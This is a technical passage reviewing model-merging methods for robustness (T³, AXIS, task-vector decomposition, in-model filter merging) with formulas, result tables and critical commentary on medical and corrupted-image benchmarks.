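A system could avoid this by computing the weight from the image itself. Imam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T³*, do this for medical images without using labels at test time. They start from CLIP and fine-tune one copy, the expert, for each of four image types: blood cells, breast ultrasound, photographs of the retina and cross-sectional retinal scans. For a test image $x$, the merged model is

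$$\theta(x) = \big(1-\lambda(x)\big)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda(x)\,\theta_{\text{expert}}.$$

The weight $\lambda(x)$ depends on how much the two models disagree. If $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{expert}}$ are their predicted probabilities, $\bar p$ is the average of the two, and $H$ is the entropy, then

$$I(x) = H(\bar p) - \tfrac12\big(H(p_{\text{pre}}) + H(p_{\text{expert}})\big), \qquad \lambda(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-I(x)}}.$$

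$I(x)$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions. It is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, if one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, $I(x)$ is 0.37 and the expert's weight is 0.59.

Imam and colleagues write that the weight shifts towards the pretrained model under severe corruption. But when a corruption makes the models disagree more, the formula raises the expert's weight. Since $I$ lies between 0 and $\log 2$, the expert's weight lies between one half and two thirds.

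A second rule then raises the expert's weight by 0.5, up to a maximum of 1, if the expert is extremely confident (an entropy below 0.05), and lowers it by 0.5 if only the pretrained model is that confident. Only this reduction can make the published procedure favour the pretrained model, and it depends on that model's confidence, not on the severity of the corruption.

Merging separately for each image is slow because the system has to run both models before it can build and run the merged one. A faster version averages $\lambda$ over each batch of 32 images and merges once per batch.

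### What happened on corrupted medical images

The corrupted test images had either noise or pixelation. Averaging accuracy over the two gives the following results, in per cent:

| Model | Blood cells | Breast ultrasound | Retinal photographs | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 13.1 | 59.0 | 43.5 | 28.3 |
| Expert | 76.2 | 75.6 | 45.9 | 55.0 |
| Midpoint of the two ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 19.5 | 72.4 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
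| T³, weight for each image | 76.0 | 75.3 | 45.6 | 54.6 |
| T³, weight for each batch | 76.4 | 76.0 | 44.1 | 55.0 |

On corrupted images, T³ does about as well as the expert alone. Most differences are tiny, and the ultrasound test set has only 156 images, so each image changes the score by 0.6 points. The fixed midpoint does much worse than the expert on blood cells and retinal scans.

This is a poor test of whether merging preserves general robustness, because the pretrained model had little to preserve. Its accuracy was close to chance even on clean images, at 16.2% on blood cells with eight classes and 23.9% on retinal scans with four. On retinal photographs it scored exactly 43.50% whether the images were clean, noisy or pixelated, which suggests that it gave nearly all of them the same label. CLIP's training on web images may make it robust on everyday photographs, but to be robust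 on blood cells it would first have to classify clean ones accurately.

T³ benefited from the pretrained model on one test without corruptions, a set of retinal photographs from another source. The expert scored 39.06% on it, the pretrained model 78.28% and T³ 78.69%. This test accounts for the per-image version's whole lead over the experts across all the shifted test sets, where it averaged 58.05% and they averaged 55.01%. T³ seems to work mainly by choosing the better of two models, and these results can be explained without assuming that it combines two kinds of robustness.

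The comparison with DaWin, an earlier method that also sets the weight for each image, is hard to interpret. Imam and colleagues give its weight as

$$\frac{H(p_{\text{expert}})}{H(p_{\text{pre}}) + H(p_{\text{expert}})},$$

which is *small* when the expert is confident. If they applied this number to the expert's weights, their version of DaWin would have favoured the less certain model. That would explain why it scored only 16.9% on clean blood cells, where the expert scored 98.7%.

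### Building a model from many task vectors

Merging can also provide a starting point for learning a new task. Osial, Wójcik and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of doing this in *Efficient Multi-Source Knowledge Transfer by Model Merging*, using CLIP and task vectors for tasks such as recognising cars, textures and traffic signs. For each of 21 target tasks, they combine vectors from the other tasks and train a few thousand parameters on clean images of the target.

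The earlier method, aTLAS, learns how strongly to add each vector. It has a separate coefficient for each source task, each layer and each section of a weight matrix. Their own method, AXIS, first breaks the vectors into simpler pieces:

1. It writes each layer's weight change as a sum of simple matrices, using the singular value decomposition $\Delta_i = \sum_j \sigma_{ij}\,u_{ij}v_{ij}^\top$. The singular value $\sigma_{ij}$ gives the strength of each piece. AXIS divides it by the size of $\Delta_i$, so that tasks with large weight changes don't crowd out the rest.
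2. It pools the pieces from all source tasks, keeps the 76 strongest in each layer and adds them up.
3. It decomposes the sum again and trains only the largest of the new singular values on the target task. The directions $u$ and $v$ stay fixed.

With the smallest number of trained values, AXIS averaged 78.5% on clean images and aTLAS averaged 75.5%. Osial and colleagues then applied 12 common corruptions at five severities. AXIS led by 2.04 points at severity 1 and by 0.83 points on average. They report a lead only for the first four severities.

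AXIS has higher robust accuracy than aTLAS, but its lead shrinks from 3 points on clean images to less than 1 on corrupted ones, so it loses about 2 points more to corruption. Its higher robust accuracy most likely just reflects better accuracy on clean images, an advantage that fades as the images get worse. The source models learned different objects and scenes, not different corruptions, so there were no separate corruption skills to combine.

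Results with missing image patches are more favourable to merging. Osial and colleagues hid random patches and varied the number of source tasks in AXIS. Going from one source task to 21 raised accuracy by 1.2 points on complete images, but by 6.7 points (from 28.7% to 35.4%) at the highest rate of missing patches in this comparison.

More than half of that 6.7-point gain came from adding the second source. Osial and colleagues always added the sources in the same order, starting with cars and textures, so part of the benefit may come from the texture vector rather than the number of models. None of the sources learned to cope with missing patches, so the gain more likely comes from a broader set of features.

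### Shared and unique parts of task vectors

If merging helps because models share something useful, one could try to extract the shared part. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, do this by comparing the directions that two task vectors change in each layer. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight changes, with singular value decompositions $W_i = U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top$, the matrices

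$$P_1 = U_1U_1^\top, \qquad P_2 = U_2U_2^\top$$

project onto the output directions that each task changes. Applying both projections leaves a direction intact if both tasks change it and removes it if it belongs to only one. For example, if the first task changes directions 1 and 2 and the second changes directions 1 and 3, only direction 1 survives.

Real task vectors seldom match exactly, so the method counts a direction as shared if its eigenvalue under $P_1P_2$ exceeds 0.85. This corresponds to an angle of less than about 23° between the two tasks' directions. With $P_{\text{shared}}$ as the projection onto all shared directions, each task vector splits into

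$$W_i^{\text{shared}} = P_{\text{shared}}W_i, \qquad W_i^{\text{unique}} = W_i - W_i^{\text{shared}}.$$

As with the matrix reading of Cai and colleagues' projection, the method fails if the weight changes are square matrices of full rank, because it would then classify everything as shared. It can separate the two parts only if the weight changes have low rank or if one first discards their weak directions.

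Damirchi and colleagues tested the parts on the glass-blurred images in MNIST-C, a collection of corrupted handwritten digits. They added different parts of the task vectors for house numbers and traffic signs to CLIP, without any vector for handwritten digits. The whole house-number vector and its unique part each helped on clean digits. On blurred digits, the unique part severely lowered accuracy, while the part shared with traffic signs raised it.

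They conclude that the shared part carries what transfers to degraded images. That is plausible, since reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs both require identifying simple shapes in photographs. But the evidence comes from one corruption on one simple dataset. Neither source model was trained specifically on glass blur, so the shared part can't be a repair for it in the way a robust weight signature would be.

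The two methods also keep opposite parts of a weight change. A signature leaves out what the robust and standard models share, while Damirchi and colleagues find the shared part useful. But they compare two ordinary tasks. A more relevant experiment would apply their method to fog-trained models from different datasets. The weight changes those models share, excluding any that clean training also produces, should be closer to general robustness to fog.

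### Merging filters within one network

One can even merge parts of a single network. Wang, Almakky and colleagues (2025), in *In-Model Merging for Enhancing the Robustness of Medical Imaging Classification Models*, fine-tune a convolutional network and repeatedly blend similar filters in the same layer. For a filter $K_i$, the method sometimes picks another filter $K_j$ at random. If their cosine similarity is above 0.3, it replaces the first with

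$$K_i \leftarrow 0.8\,K_i + 0.2\,K_j.$$

This makes similar filters more alike, which the researchers expect to reduce redundancy and overfitting. With a VGG-19, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 92.4% on tissue images, from 74.5% to 76.0% on skin lesions, and from 94.1% to 94.8% on blood cells.

These results are all on the standard test images. The paper uses "robustness" to mean higher accuracy that varies less between training runs, and it doesn't test corrupted images. The merging can't combine skills from different models or restore a pretrained model's weights, because it uses only the current network's own filters.

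Its most relevant result is that, on chest X-rays, blending filters only from the tenth layer onwards worked better for most diseases than also blending those in earlier layers. The early filters apparently need to stay different from one another, even on clean images. A patch that changes only the early layers could therefore reduce clean accuracy if it makes their filters too similar.
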